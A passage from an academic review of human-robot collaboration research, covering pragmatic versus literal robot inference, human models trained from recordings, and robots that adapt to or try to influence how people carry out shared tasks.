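A model can better predict the action $x$ for a given goal by more closely matching how common the action is overall, $m(x)$, but this doesn't help the robot identify the goal. Model 1's predictions are better largely because they include more tomatoes.

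The example also depends on a poor prior, since she wanted soup six times out of nine. If the robot started with a probability of 2/3 for soup, Model 1 would score about 0.148 and Model 2 would score 0.128, so the better predictor would also be better at inference. The example proves that the better predictor can be worse at inference, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It still gives designers a reason to test a human model on the inferences they need from it.

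Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They prove that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred θ. To do this they have to invent a person whose behaviour is odd at exactly the actions in the robot's data. They then rule out such cases by assuming that action probabilities are strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Under this assumption,

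$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the robot's estimate, $\theta^*$ is the true value, and $c$ is the strength of the log-concavity. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's action probabilities $\tilde\pi$ are from the person's actual ones $\pi^*$.

This bound is compatible with the kitchen example. It limits how wrong the robot can be, and the limit tightens as the model improves, but when two models are both imperfect, the one that predicts less accurately may still give the better estimate.

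$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ also shows why the two mistakes about teaching are unequal. Suppose a person in the block task wants B. If she is teaching and the robot assumes that she is literal, the divergence is log 2 (about 0.69). If she is literal and the robot assumes that she is a perfect teacher, the divergence is infinite, because half the time she takes an action to which the robot assigns zero probability.

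Hong and colleagues also simulated a person who is still learning, in a game where the player lands a spacecraft. They stopped the simulated pilot's training at different stages and found that errors in the inferred landing site grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the robot's model and the pilot's behaviour. But the pilot was learning to fly and had no information about the robot's inferences, and each test kept its policy fixed at one stage of training. They also built a model from the flights of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The robot's error shrank as its model came closer to these people's behaviour.

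Other kinds of wrong assumption can do harm too. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared robots that knew a person's kind of irrationality with robots that always assumed Boltzmann noise. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationalities. In one case, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she hasn't considered a more distant one, and the robot concludes that she doesn't much value the distant one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers robots that are wrong about which options a person had. Some of these errors do much less harm than others, so the paper suggests that designers could deliberately favour the milder ones. The same reasoning supports choosing a literal robot because its mistakes do less harm.

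### A person with no way to correct the robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a literal robot can leave a person with no way of getting what she wants. Let $b$ be the robot's belief in shape A before she acts. If the robot assumes a perfectly rational literal human, a block at the side raises this belief to

$$\frac{b\cdot 1}{b\cdot 1+(1-b)\cdot\tfrac12}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

They call this the inference ceiling. It is below 1/2 whenever $b$ is below 1/3, and at $b = 0.25$ it is 0.4. Assuming the person is more rational can't raise it, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality. The ceiling arises because the best move for A is also one of the best moves for B. In general, if $k$ moves are optimal for her goal, and all of them are among the $m$ moves optimal for a rival goal, the ceiling is $mb/(mb + k(1-b))$.

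Her only other option is to put the block on top. Shape A has no block there, so that move rules out A, and the robot completes B by adding a block at the side. With $b = 0.25$, the pair builds B whichever option she chooses.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore call the literal robot "short-term incorrigible". In their sense, a robot is corrigible if, whatever it believes at the start, the person has some action that gets it to help with her actual goal. This is narrower than the way people often use the word, for a machine that lets them correct it or switch it off.

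The literal robot gets stuck because the task is so short and because the person can't speak or take a block away. A block at the side doubles the odds on A, from 1:3 to 2:3. If she could make a second choice of the same kind before the robot had to act, the odds would rise to 4:3 and the robot would build A.

### Finding a code in one round

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution also builds up from a literal human, but it numbers the levels differently. H0 is the literal human. R1 is the literal robot, which chooses its actions with some Boltzmann noise. H2 is the pedagogic human, who predicts how R1 will respond to each of her possible actions. R3 is the pragmatic robot, which interprets her action as H2's and chooses the best response. To keep the calculation short, R1, H2 and R3 value the future as if everyone will know the goal from the next step on.

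In the block task, each correctly placed block scores +1 and each misplaced block scores −1. This example uses $b = 0.25$ and a rather noisy R1, with rationality $\beta^R = 1$. If the person starts on top, R1 is sure that she wants B and misplaces its block only about 12 percent of the time. If she starts at the side, R1 is unsure and puts its block at the side about 40 percent of the time. A person who wants B therefore expects 1.76 points from starting on top and 1.20 from starting at the side. A person who wants A expects 0.80 from the side and −0.24 from the top.

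The best first move now depends on which shape the human wants, although a literal human who wanted B would have been indifferent. If H2 is perfectly rational and places a block at the side, R3 can be certain that she wants A and adds a second block there, for any prior strictly between 0 and 1. If H2 is less rational ($\beta^H = 5$), R3's belief in A rises from 0.25 to about 0.86.

The code depends on R1's mistakes. If R1 never made any, a person who wanted B would get it from either first move and would have no reason to prefer the top. At $\beta^R = 10$, R1 makes mistakes so rarely that starting on top is worth only 0.04 points more. She would then need a rationality of about 83 to choose the top twenty times as often as the side, compared with about 5 at $\beta^R = 1$, and few people would plan around errors this rare. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that, for priors below 1/3, the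 rationality required grows exponentially with $\beta^R$.

They might arrive at the same code more simply, since starting on top is a natural way to show that a shape has a block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compare the code to a Schelling focal point, a solution that people settle on because it stands out. In their method, the literal human's behaviour determines which code stands out, so the designer no longer has to choose arbitrarily among equally good codes. Experiments would need to test whether the same code stands out to actual users.

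The paper's main theorem covers action-separable games, which meet two conditions. First, each goal must have at least one best move for H2, and no move may be best for two goals. Second, after H2 signals the goal with her move, the pair must still be able to earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

Her move identifies the goal, so R3 becomes certain of it. Because the move loses no reward, this pair of policies still earns the full-information reward. No pair can earn more, whatever the goal, so this one is optimal and going beyond R3 would not increase the reward. It is also an equilibrium, because the two parties share the reward, so neither can gain by changing policy alone.

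The block task meets both conditions. The paperclip game meets neither, because people with many different values of θ would make one of each item, and a person with θ = 0.49 gives up a little reward on her own turn by doing so. The first condition also requires at least as many distinguishable moves as goals. The kitchen has four actions, so a single move can distinguish at most four recipes, and a building task with $10^{400}$ possible goals has far too many to tell apart this way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the cases in which a move only narrows down the goals.

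They also provide an algorithm that checks the conditions and returns the code if one exists. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the numbers of human and robot actions, so it is fast enough for a robot to run while working.

To illustrate the results, they calculated both robots' beliefs in the block task for a range of priors and levels of rationality. As the assumed human rationality increases, the literal robot's belief levels off at the ceiling, while R3's passes 1/2 and approaches 1. There were no human participants, and the simulated person doesn't learn. *One Step to Alignment* (Lazarski, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis with the same results, calls the robot "corrigible by design". That is too strong a description of the robot alone, because the person also has to use the code.

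### Average success and control

Milli and Dragan compare average payoffs, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac ask whether the person can achieve each goal she might have. In the block task, literal people succeed 75 percent of the time with the literal robot and 62.5 percent with the pragmatic one. But everyone who wants A fails with the literal robot, whatever they do. With the pragmatic robot, half of those who want B fail, but any of them can succeed next time by starting on top. At least for this task and prior, this supports Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's claim that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even when its model of them is wrong.

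That control is of little use to someone who doesn't know she has it. Milli and Dragan's experiment gives reason for caution, because people who were trying to teach departed from the model enough to cancel the pragmatic robot's advantage. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have no human data to counter this result. However, the participants who taught in Milli and Dragan's experiment had no feedback to adjust to.

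If people do adjust, waiting for them to start teaching before making the robot pragmatic may be a mistake. When the prior for A is 1/4, the literal robot builds B whether or not the person teaches, so experience with it gives her no reason to start. With the pragmatic robot, a person who wants B fails every time she starts at the side and succeeds every time she starts on top, and she could notice this pattern. If the prior for A is above 1/3, however, the literal robot also builds A after a block at the side and B after a block on top. She then has the same reason to learn the code, and once she has learned it, the pragmatic robot does no better than the literal one.

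## How well do robots trained on a fixed model of people work with real people?

Most working assistants rest on a model of the person that their designers fix in advance. There is a good case for this. Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, show that once the human policy is fixed and known, an assistance game becomes a problem for a single agent. The person becomes part of the robot's environment, as in the model by Fern and colleagues. If she has goal $\theta$, the chance that the world moves from $s$ to $s'$ when the robot takes action $a^R$ is

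$$T'(s' \mid s, a^R; \theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid s; \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R),$$

and the reward is an average over her actions in the same way. The robot still has to infer θ from what she does. *AssistanceZero* calls the result an assistance POMDP.

With a fixed model of the person, the planner only has to choose the robot's own action at each step, as in the method by Malik and colleagues. In their method, the person reacts to the robot's plan, but with a fixed model she doesn't have to know that the robot has a plan, and nobody has to choose between equilibria.

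### Helping before the goal is clear

The usual alternative to assistance is reward learning, in which the robot first learns what the person wants and then acts on it. Shah and colleagues compare the two using the example of a robot that has to bake a pie while the person is out. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but every pie needs dough. An assisting robot makes the dough, waits for her to come home, asks which filling she wants, and adds it. If she will be back too late, it bakes the pie she is most likely to want.

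As a made-up example, suppose the robot has eight steps and scores a point only for the right pie. The dough takes two steps, the filling one, baking two, and asking her one. The robot gives apple a probability of 1/2. If she comes home after step 4, the robot has already made the dough, so it can ask in step 5 and have the pie ready at the end of step 8. A robot that had to finish learning before it started work would begin the dough in step 6 and need until step 10, so it would have to skip the question and bake an apple pie, which is right half the time.

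So if she returns after step 3 or 4, starting on the dough doubles the expected score, from 1/2 to 1. If she returns earlier, both robots have time to ask and still bake. If she returns later, neither does.

The robot can use the same reasoning to decide when to ask. Learning which filling the person wants is worth half a point here, so the robot should ask if asking loses only 0.1 points. If it were already 95 percent sure the person wanted apple, the answer would be worth only 0.05 points, and it should bake without asking. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, the robot asks how to dispose of a wormy apple only if it finds one.

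In the model, a robot that helps while it learns can't do worse than one that learns first, because it can also choose to learn first and act later. The robot needs a correct model of how the person answers and when she'll be home, but she doesn't need to teach it or know anything about what it believes. The claim that helping while learning beats learning first therefore depends less on a matched pair of policies than the other four conclusions drawn from assistance games do.

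The model of the person must be accurate in the situations that the robot's own plan creates. If the robot saves up its questions for the moment the person walks in, she may get tired of this and start saying that any pie will do. A designer who knew how her answers would change could add her patience to the hidden state, and the problem would still have only one decision maker, but designers usually don't know this.

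### Copies of the robot or copies of people

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried a crude model of people, trained to imitate recordings of them. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. Both players know this reward from the start, so there is no uncertainty about θ and this isn't an assistance game. It does test whether a robot can fit in with the way a person works.

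Some of the robots learned by playing with copies of themselves (self-play) or with a small population of agents trained together. For the others, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and split the recordings in two. They trained a model to imitate human play on the first half, and the robots practiced with it. They trained a second model on the other half to stand in for an unfamiliar person in the tests.

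The self-play robots did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the stand-in, because they had learned routines that work only if the partner does exactly its part. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and stood waiting for soup there while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they moved as if traffic flowed one way, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The robot trained with the imitation used both pots, and for some errands it let its partner choose the route.

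Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each of them with one type of robot in all five kitchens. The robot trained on human play scored higher than both other robots in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than the robots trained by self-play (p = .01) and by the population method (p < .01). In some kitchens it also did better with people than people did with each other.

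These results exclude 41 games. In many of them, people seemed to be testing the robot, for example by getting in its way, instead of cooking. When the analysis includes the uncooperative games, the advantage over self-play falls just short of significance (p = .06). Excluding people who aren't trying is reasonable, but a person might also begin to learn about an unfamiliar robot by testing it, so the cleaned data may understate how much people experiment.

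The gap between the robots was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because people adapted. In the smallest kitchen, the self-play robots kept trying to take one route to the serving counter even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to keep clear. Adapting mainly helped the self-play robots, which had the strangest habits. The robot trained on human play couldn't take advantage of people's learning because its practice partner never learned. Carroll and colleagues offer all this as speculation and did not measure how people's play changed, but they list "humans who learn" among the things they would like to model.

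Their simulations also show the risk of relying too heavily on a model. A planner did well when it knew exactly how its partner would behave. But when it planned around the first imitation and cooked with the second, the pair often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing, even though both imitations came from the same pool of players. This was partly a result of the set-up, because the planner needed partners that never acted at random and so could not break out of a loop by luck.

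Researchers have since replaced the single imitated partner, mostly with varied pools of artificial ones. These pools also miss some kinds of human behavior. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and only picks up tomatoes. A robot trained with a pool of high-scoring partners ignored this and put onions in with her tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. The paper recommends adding partners whose preferences lower their scores.

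*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained on a deliberately wide range of conventions beat the average score with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). Of 5,000 situations this agent met while working with people, only 2,349 clearly fitted a single known convention. Some of its success may therefore come from practising in a wider range of situations rather than from learning the right convention. Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation for their own results and thought it unlikely.

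### Building houses with an unknown blueprint

In Overcooked, the robot knows which soups score points. *AssistanceZero* studies a harder problem, in which the assistant doesn't know the goal. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, following a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The grid is 11 by 10 by 10, with ten types of block (counting air), and the pair gains a point for each correct change and loses one for each wrong change. There are about $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. Some kinds of help still require little knowledge of the goal. For example, when the person has marked out a foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing what the walls will look like.

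An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost it points, so it stopped placing them. Laidlaw and colleagues solved this by separating goal prediction from action selection. Their method extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero can search this way because it is given the rules and the conditions for winning. The assistant isn't given the person's next action or the design of the house, so a neural network has to predict both from the history of the game.

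The search then goes as follows:

1. Pick an action for the assistant that the network rates highly or that has done well in the search so far.
2. Draw a human action from the network's predictions.
3. Score the two actions by averaging over the houses that the network considers possible.
4. Continue from the resulting position until the search reaches one it hasn't seen, and use the network's estimate of the reward still to come.
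5. Pass the total back to the earlier positions and start again.

The assistant is more likely to take an action the more often the search has tried it. Training then adjusts the network towards the search's choices and what actually happened. A simulated person completed about 71 percent of the house when working alone. With that person, the assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person placed or broke from 200 to 158. Once trained, the assistant did just as well with the search turned off, so the benefit came from searching during training.

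All this still needs a human policy, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Their data were 18 recorded games played by five people, with an experienced player helping in half of the games. The table shows the two models that only pursue reward and the best model of each of the other two kinds. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on the actions of people building alone, and lower is better.

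| Model of the person | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The PPO model approximates the Boltzmann human that most of the theory assumes. It predicts people's actions least accurately and builds much too fast. Assistants trained with either of the reward-only models performed worst when paired with other simulated people. The pure imitation model predicts well, but its small mistakes accumulate and it falls behind. The combined model searches for rewarding actions while staying close to what people did in the recordings, and the researchers used it to train the assistant for their study with people.

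They also found that a model with a memory of the game predicted people better. Without the memory, the model's error rose from 1.89 to 2.13. In the formal game, the person's action depends only on the current state and her goal, so the memory shouldn't help. They suggest that the memory lets the model infer the player's skill. It might also help the model detect changes in people's approach as they build. Either way, this is evidence against the second conclusion, that a robot needs to remember only the state and its belief about θ.

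Sixteen people then each built a house once for practice and built the same house four more times: alone, with the assistant, with an AI trained to imitate a human helper, and with a human expert. With the assistant, they needed significantly fewer actions than alone (p < 0.05). They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained AI and 4.0 for the expert. Several were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant broke the others of the same kind.

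This is the best evidence so far that a fixed model of people can produce an assistant that real people find useful when it doesn't know their goal. The model came from only five people, none of whom had built with this assistant.

The study by Laidlaw and colleagues doesn't show whether participants changed their behaviour. The researchers expected people to get faster as they rebuilt the same house, so they varied the order of the four conditions in a Latin square, with each condition equally often first, second, third and last. That keeps practice from favouring one condition over another, but it also averages away any change in how people behave, and the paper reports no measurement of such change over the session. A participant who noticed that the assistant learns from corrections might have started breaking a block on purpose to show it something, and we couldn't tell from the published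 results. Each person also built only one house with each assistant, which is too little to show whether responses drift over many meetings.

### When the partner changes

A robot can also be designed to work out which of a range of fixed partners it has. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, do this with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. They created 36 simulated partners with different hidden preferences and trained a best response to each. The transformer learns from records of earlier games with a partner to predict what the best response to that partner would do. When it plays with someone new, its weights stay the same, but it bases its actions on a record of the last five games.

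In Overcooked, they tested it both with simulated partners it hadn't met and with 36 people, who each played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents. These are the average scores in the ring-shaped kitchen:

| Agent | Simulated partners | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| Trained with a varied pool (MEP) | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| Imitation of best responses | 26.2 | 51.0 |
| Trained with partners with hidden preferences (HSP) | 41.1 | 40.5 |

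HSP came first with simulated partners and last with people, while CooT went from third to first. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, since each simulated partner played 50 games, but the change in order is a good reason to distrust rankings that come only from simulation, including rankings of human models.

Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner, but its adaptivity rating was only slightly higher than MEP's (3.1 against 2.9). Over eight rounds, the person and the robot can each adapt to the other, and an average score can't separate the two effects.

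Wang and colleagues also had CooT play several games with one simulated partner and then swapped in another. One type of partner disliked standing still, one liked it, and one avoided picking up dishes. Across the six possible swaps, CooT took between one and six games, with an average of 3.67, to score as well as it would have if it had played with the new partner from the start.

After five games with the new partner, CooT's memory contains nothing about the old one, so forgetting alone could explain the three recoveries that took five or six games. The other three took only one or two games. In those cases, CooT may have recognised the new partner quickly, or its old way of playing may have suited the new partner fairly well.

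Recovering from a swap is useful, but it isn't coadaptation. The experimenters changed the partner regardless of what CooT did, and the new partner followed a fixed policy, so the best response stayed the same while CooT looked for it. When a person is adapting too, the robot's attempt to suit her changes what she does next.

Suppose a person and a robot start with opposite codes for bread and meat, and after each meal each adopts the code the other just used. Either would get only one meal wrong if moved from a partner with a fixed code to a partner with the opposite fixed code. But when the two are paired with each other, both switch after every meal, so their codes stay opposite and they get every meal wrong.

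## How can a robot plan for a person who may switch strategy during the task?

When a robot and its human partner follow different strategies, the robot can plan better if it can predict whether the partner will switch to its strategy. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) proposed a simple way to predict this, the bounded-memory adaptation model. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) reported further experiments with the model.

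Their main example is a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. They first have to turn it, in either direction. One direction leaves the robot facing the door, so its forward camera can see the exit. The other leaves the robot facing the room, and the pair can still get out but is less likely to do it well. The person doesn't know about the camera and may prefer the second direction. The table moves only if both turn it the same way.

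### Modes, memory and adaptability

A mode is one way of doing the task, and it specifies what both parties do. The table task has two modes, clockwise and counter-clockwise. At each step the person follows a mode $m_H$ and sees the robot follow a mode $m_R$. If the two differ, her mode at the next step is

$$m_H' = \begin{cases} m_R & \text{with probability } \alpha,\\ m_H & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha.\end{cases}$$

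Her adaptability, α, ranges from 0, where she never switches, to 1, where she switches after a single disagreement. In tasks with more than two modes, a small extra probability allows for actions that fit neither $m_H$ nor $m_R$.

The person's memory is bounded because she considers only the last $k$ steps. The model takes $m_H$ and $m_R$ to be the modes that she and the robot followed most often in those steps. This limit draws on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people often lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. A short memory also keeps planning manageable, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with $k$.

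Unlike the equilibrium partner, the person in this model doesn't work out which way of turning the table is better, and she is just as likely to copy a bad robot as a good one.

The robot doesn't know α, so it keeps a belief over five possible values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It can see the other relevant variables, which are the table's angle and the recent modes. With $k = 3$ there are 734 visible states, or 3,670 when combined with the five values of α, few enough for a standard approximate planner.

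The planner treats α as fixed throughout the task. The person's behaviour can change, but only by a fixed rule, so she is still part of the robot's environment. The robot needs to remember more than the second conclusion from assistance games allows, because her next move depends on the recent modes as well as the table's position.

### When to insist and when to give way

Suppose the robot starts by treating all five values of α as equally likely. At the first step, the robot turns the table one way and the person turns it the other. Her choice isn't evidence about α, because she hasn't yet had anything to adapt to. At the next step, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by $1-\alpha$ if she insists on her direction, or by α if she switches, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

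| After the first clash | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Expected α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response yet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| She insists once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| She insists twice | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |
| She switches at once | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

Once the robot and the person agree on a mode, the robot's belief about her willingness to change stays the same, because her staying in that mode gives no evidence about it.

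Whether the robot should keep insisting depends on the payoffs. In a later simulation of the same task, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave the better goal 20 points and the worse one 15, and discounted rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. To simplify, suppose that each refusal costs one step and that the dispute ends as soon as the robot gives way. If the robot expects an adaptability of $a$, insisting once more is worth

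$$20a + 0.9\cdot 15\,(1-a) = 13.5 + 6.5a,$$

while giving way now is worth 15. Insisting is therefore better when $a$ is above 3/13, or about 0.23. The robot insists again after one refusal, when $a$ is 0.25, and gives way after two, when $a$ is 0.17. Looking further ahead wouldn't change this, since every refusal lowers $a$.

The robot gives way because the table won't move while the robot and the person push against each other. This reward doesn't include her preference or feelings.

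In the table task, the robot starts testing the person's adaptability immediately. Nikolaidis and colleagues note that in a task with several stages, the robot might disagree with her at a stage where delay does little harm, even if she is doing that stage well, to find out how she will respond later.

### Sixty-nine people and a table

Nikolaidis and colleagues first tried $k = 1$ in a pilot with 30 people. In 23 percent of the samples, the person and the robot changed modes simultaneously and so still disagreed. The person then often went back to her original mode. Because the robot had followed that mode one step earlier, it inferred that she was copying it and did not yield, when she was in fact insisting on her own choice. With $k = 3$, it interpreted the same moves correctly.

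For the main study, they recruited people online and kept the 69 who started out preferring the worse goal. To encourage that preference, the researchers had tilted the table slightly, so that the worse goal looked closer. Participants clicked a button to turn the table and saw a video of it moving if the robot had chosen the same direction. Each person worked with one of three robots:

- a fixed robot that always turned towards the better goal;
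- a mutually adaptive robot that used the bounded-memory model;
- a cross-trained robot, which swapped roles with the person for a round to learn her preference and then followed it.

With the adaptive robot, 13 of 23 people (57 percent) ended up at the better goal, compared with 6 of 23 (26 percent) with the cross-trained robot (p = 0.036). Everyone reached the better goal with the fixed robot, because they could not finish any other way.

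People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the fixed one, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048), and they were no more satisfied with it. The adaptive robot's ratings for trustworthiness, actions and collaboration were not meaningfully worse than the cross-trained robot's. One person who had given in to the fixed robot called it "stubborn". Several who had adapted invented explanations for the robot's behaviour, such as that it might be unable to move backwards.

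The robot changed what people did without losing much of their goodwill. But no participant carried a real table or saw one hit a door frame, so none of them had evidence that the robot's way was better. The study measured how many people the robot could bring to the goal the researchers had labelled better.

### People notice that the robot gives way

Nikolaidis and colleagues expected people to trust the adaptive robot more after it gave way to them, and then to be more willing to follow it. They had 43 people do the table task twice, and reset the robot's belief about α in between. Trust rose among those who had insisted on their own way the first time (p < 0.001). But only 3 of those 23 people switched the second time, and the total number who followed the robot rose from 20 to 23, not a significant change. The people who had insisted also became more confident in their own ability, and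 they had little reason to try another way because their own had already got the table out.

The researchers then tried a different task, in which a person and a robot meet in a hallway and have to pass on opposite sides. They set the robot to prefer whichever side the person had chosen. Among 65 people who did only this task, 48 percent gave way to the robot. Another 58 did the table task first. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 21 percent gave way in the hallway, compared with 50 percent of those who had adapted.

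People who had adapted to the robot with the table were no more obliging in the hallway than newcomers, but those who had seen it give way were much less so. Some people are probably just more stubborn than others, but this pattern suggests that seeing the robot give way also contributed to the gap. Explanations from the people who had seen this support that reading. One wrote that HERB, the robot, "would eventually figure it out and move in the opposite direction". This person was predicting the robot's policy and choosing a good response to it.

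The effect was weak, and the comparison with newcomers is between separate groups. Still, the result suggests that α partly reflects what the person expects of the robot, and that the robot's concessions can change this expectation. The planner can't account for this. When the robot gives way, the planner counts the points the robot will earn in this task but leaves out what the person will learn from the concession. It is also unclear whether a robot's influence fades over a longer series of meetings.

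### Sharing a joystick

The incentive to give way disappears when only the robot can move things. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) studied a person who uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two bottles, worth 11 and 10 points. The arm can ignore the joystick, so a robot rewarded only for reaching the better bottle would do so. The researchers therefore took 0.32 points from the robot for each step on which it clearly headed for a different bottle from the person's. Four such steps would lose the robot more than the one point it could gain by reaching the better bottle.

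The robot also has to infer which bottle the person wants, since joystick movements are noisy and pushing forward could lead to either. It keeps a joint belief about her goal and her α. She is uncertain about the robot's goal in turn, so the chance that she switches to another mode $m'$ is

$$\alpha \cdot P(m_R = m' \mid \text{the robot's recent moves}).$$

If the arm moves straight ahead, she can't tell which bottle it is heading for. That halves the penalty, but it also halves the chance that she will switch.

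Fifty-one people each cleared the bottles three times. Before they began, they said which bottle they wanted first, and the researchers made the other one the better goal. One robot always went for that other bottle, one always followed the person, and one used the adaptive model. With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people had switched to the other bottle by the final trial, and 12 had done so at least once. With the robot that followed them, 15 of 17 stuck with their original choice every time.

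The adaptive robot scored significantly higher than the one that followed people and significantly lower than the fixed one. People gave it an average trust rating of 3.94 out of 5. They trusted it more than they trusted the fixed robot (p = 0.010), and not significantly less than the one that followed them. The instructions may explain part of the difference in trust between the adaptive and fixed robots. The researchers told people with the two adaptive robots that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they report no such warning for the fixed one.

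In simulations, the robot also sometimes failed to give way to people with α = 0. They had begun by pushing forward, and by the time the robot recognised that they wouldn't adapt, the arm was so close to the robot's bottle that it carried on to it.

### A person with the wrong payoffs

In the bounded-memory model, a person either adopts the robot's whole strategy or ignores it. But people often learn about a robot piece by piece. If a robot knocks a bin off the table while reaching for a bottle, the person will probably move the bin next time, but she has learned nothing about whether the robot can lift a heavier bottle.

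*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models this problem as a repeated game. A matrix $R$ gives the reward that both parties receive for each combination of a robot action (a row) and a human action (a column). The robot knows $R$, but the person has her own matrix $R^H$, which may be wrong. In each round the robot plays a row, and she replies with the action that looks best in that row of $R^H$. With probability α she then learns the true entries of that row, and otherwise she learns nothing. She never forgets a row she has learned.

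The difficulty of planning depends on when she learns and whether the robot can tell. The paper gives three versions, with $m$ robot actions and $T$ rounds:

| Model | When she may learn the row | How the robot finds out | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Before she replies | From the reward in the same round | Time proportional to $mT$ |
| M2 | After she replies | Before the next round, for example by asking her | Time proportional to $mT$ |
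| M3 | After she replies | From her reply when it plays the row again | $3^m$ states |

In M3, either the robot hasn't played a given row, the person may or may not have learned it, or she has shown that she knows it. With ten robot actions, these three possibilities per row give 3^10 = 59,049 states. M1 and M2 need fewer states because, under the optimal policy, once the person has learned a row, the robot keeps playing the best row she knows until the end. An unknown row worth trying later would have been worth trying earlier, when more rounds remained to use what she learned.

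In a small example in M1, row A yields 10 if the person has learned it and 2 if she hasn't, while row B always yields 6. Before she replies, she learns row A with probability 0.3.

With one round left, A is worth $0.3\cdot10 + 0.7\cdot2 = 4.4$ on average, so the robot should play B. With two rounds left, the robot could show A and return to B if she doesn't learn it, which is worth

$$0.3\cdot 20 + 0.7\,(2+6) = 11.6.$$

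Playing B twice is worth 12, so B is still better. With three rounds left, showing A is worth

$$0.3\cdot 30 + 0.7\,(2+12) = 18.8,$$

against 18 for B. The robot should therefore show A now, and settle for B if she doesn't learn. Playing B first and showing A afterwards would earn only $6 + 11.6 = 17.6$.

A robot that assumed a fixed person, who always gets A wrong, would never show A. But the advantage of showing A depends on a good estimate of α. With three rounds left, showing A is better than leaving the person as she is only if α is above 0.25. At α = 0.2, showing A has a value of 17.2, which is lower than the value of leaving her as she is. Unlike the bounded-memory robot, this robot doesn't infer α from the person's behaviour, so the designer has to supply it.

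### Failing on purpose

The experiment used a table with cups and two bottles. The person could put cups in a blue bin, move the bins or empty a bottle of water. The robot could pick up bottles, with two weaknesses that people didn't know about. Reaching for the nearest bottle would push the blue bin off the table unless someone had moved it, and the far bottle was too heavy for its motors unless someone had emptied it. The reward was the number of objects in the bins at the end of the round:

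| Robot's action | She clears the cups | She also moves the bin | She also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Nikolaidis and colleagues compared two robots over three rounds, with α set to 0.9 for both. The first robot's model assumed that a person learns only the row she has seen, so the robot went for both bottles from the start to let her see it fail. Under this model, that plan earns $0 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 7.56$ points on average. The second robot's model assumed that a person who learns anything learns the whole matrix. This robot went for the nearest bottle first, to get 1 point instead of 0, and for both bottles in the next two rounds. If the person learns only the row she has seen, the second robot's plan earns $1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6$ points on average.

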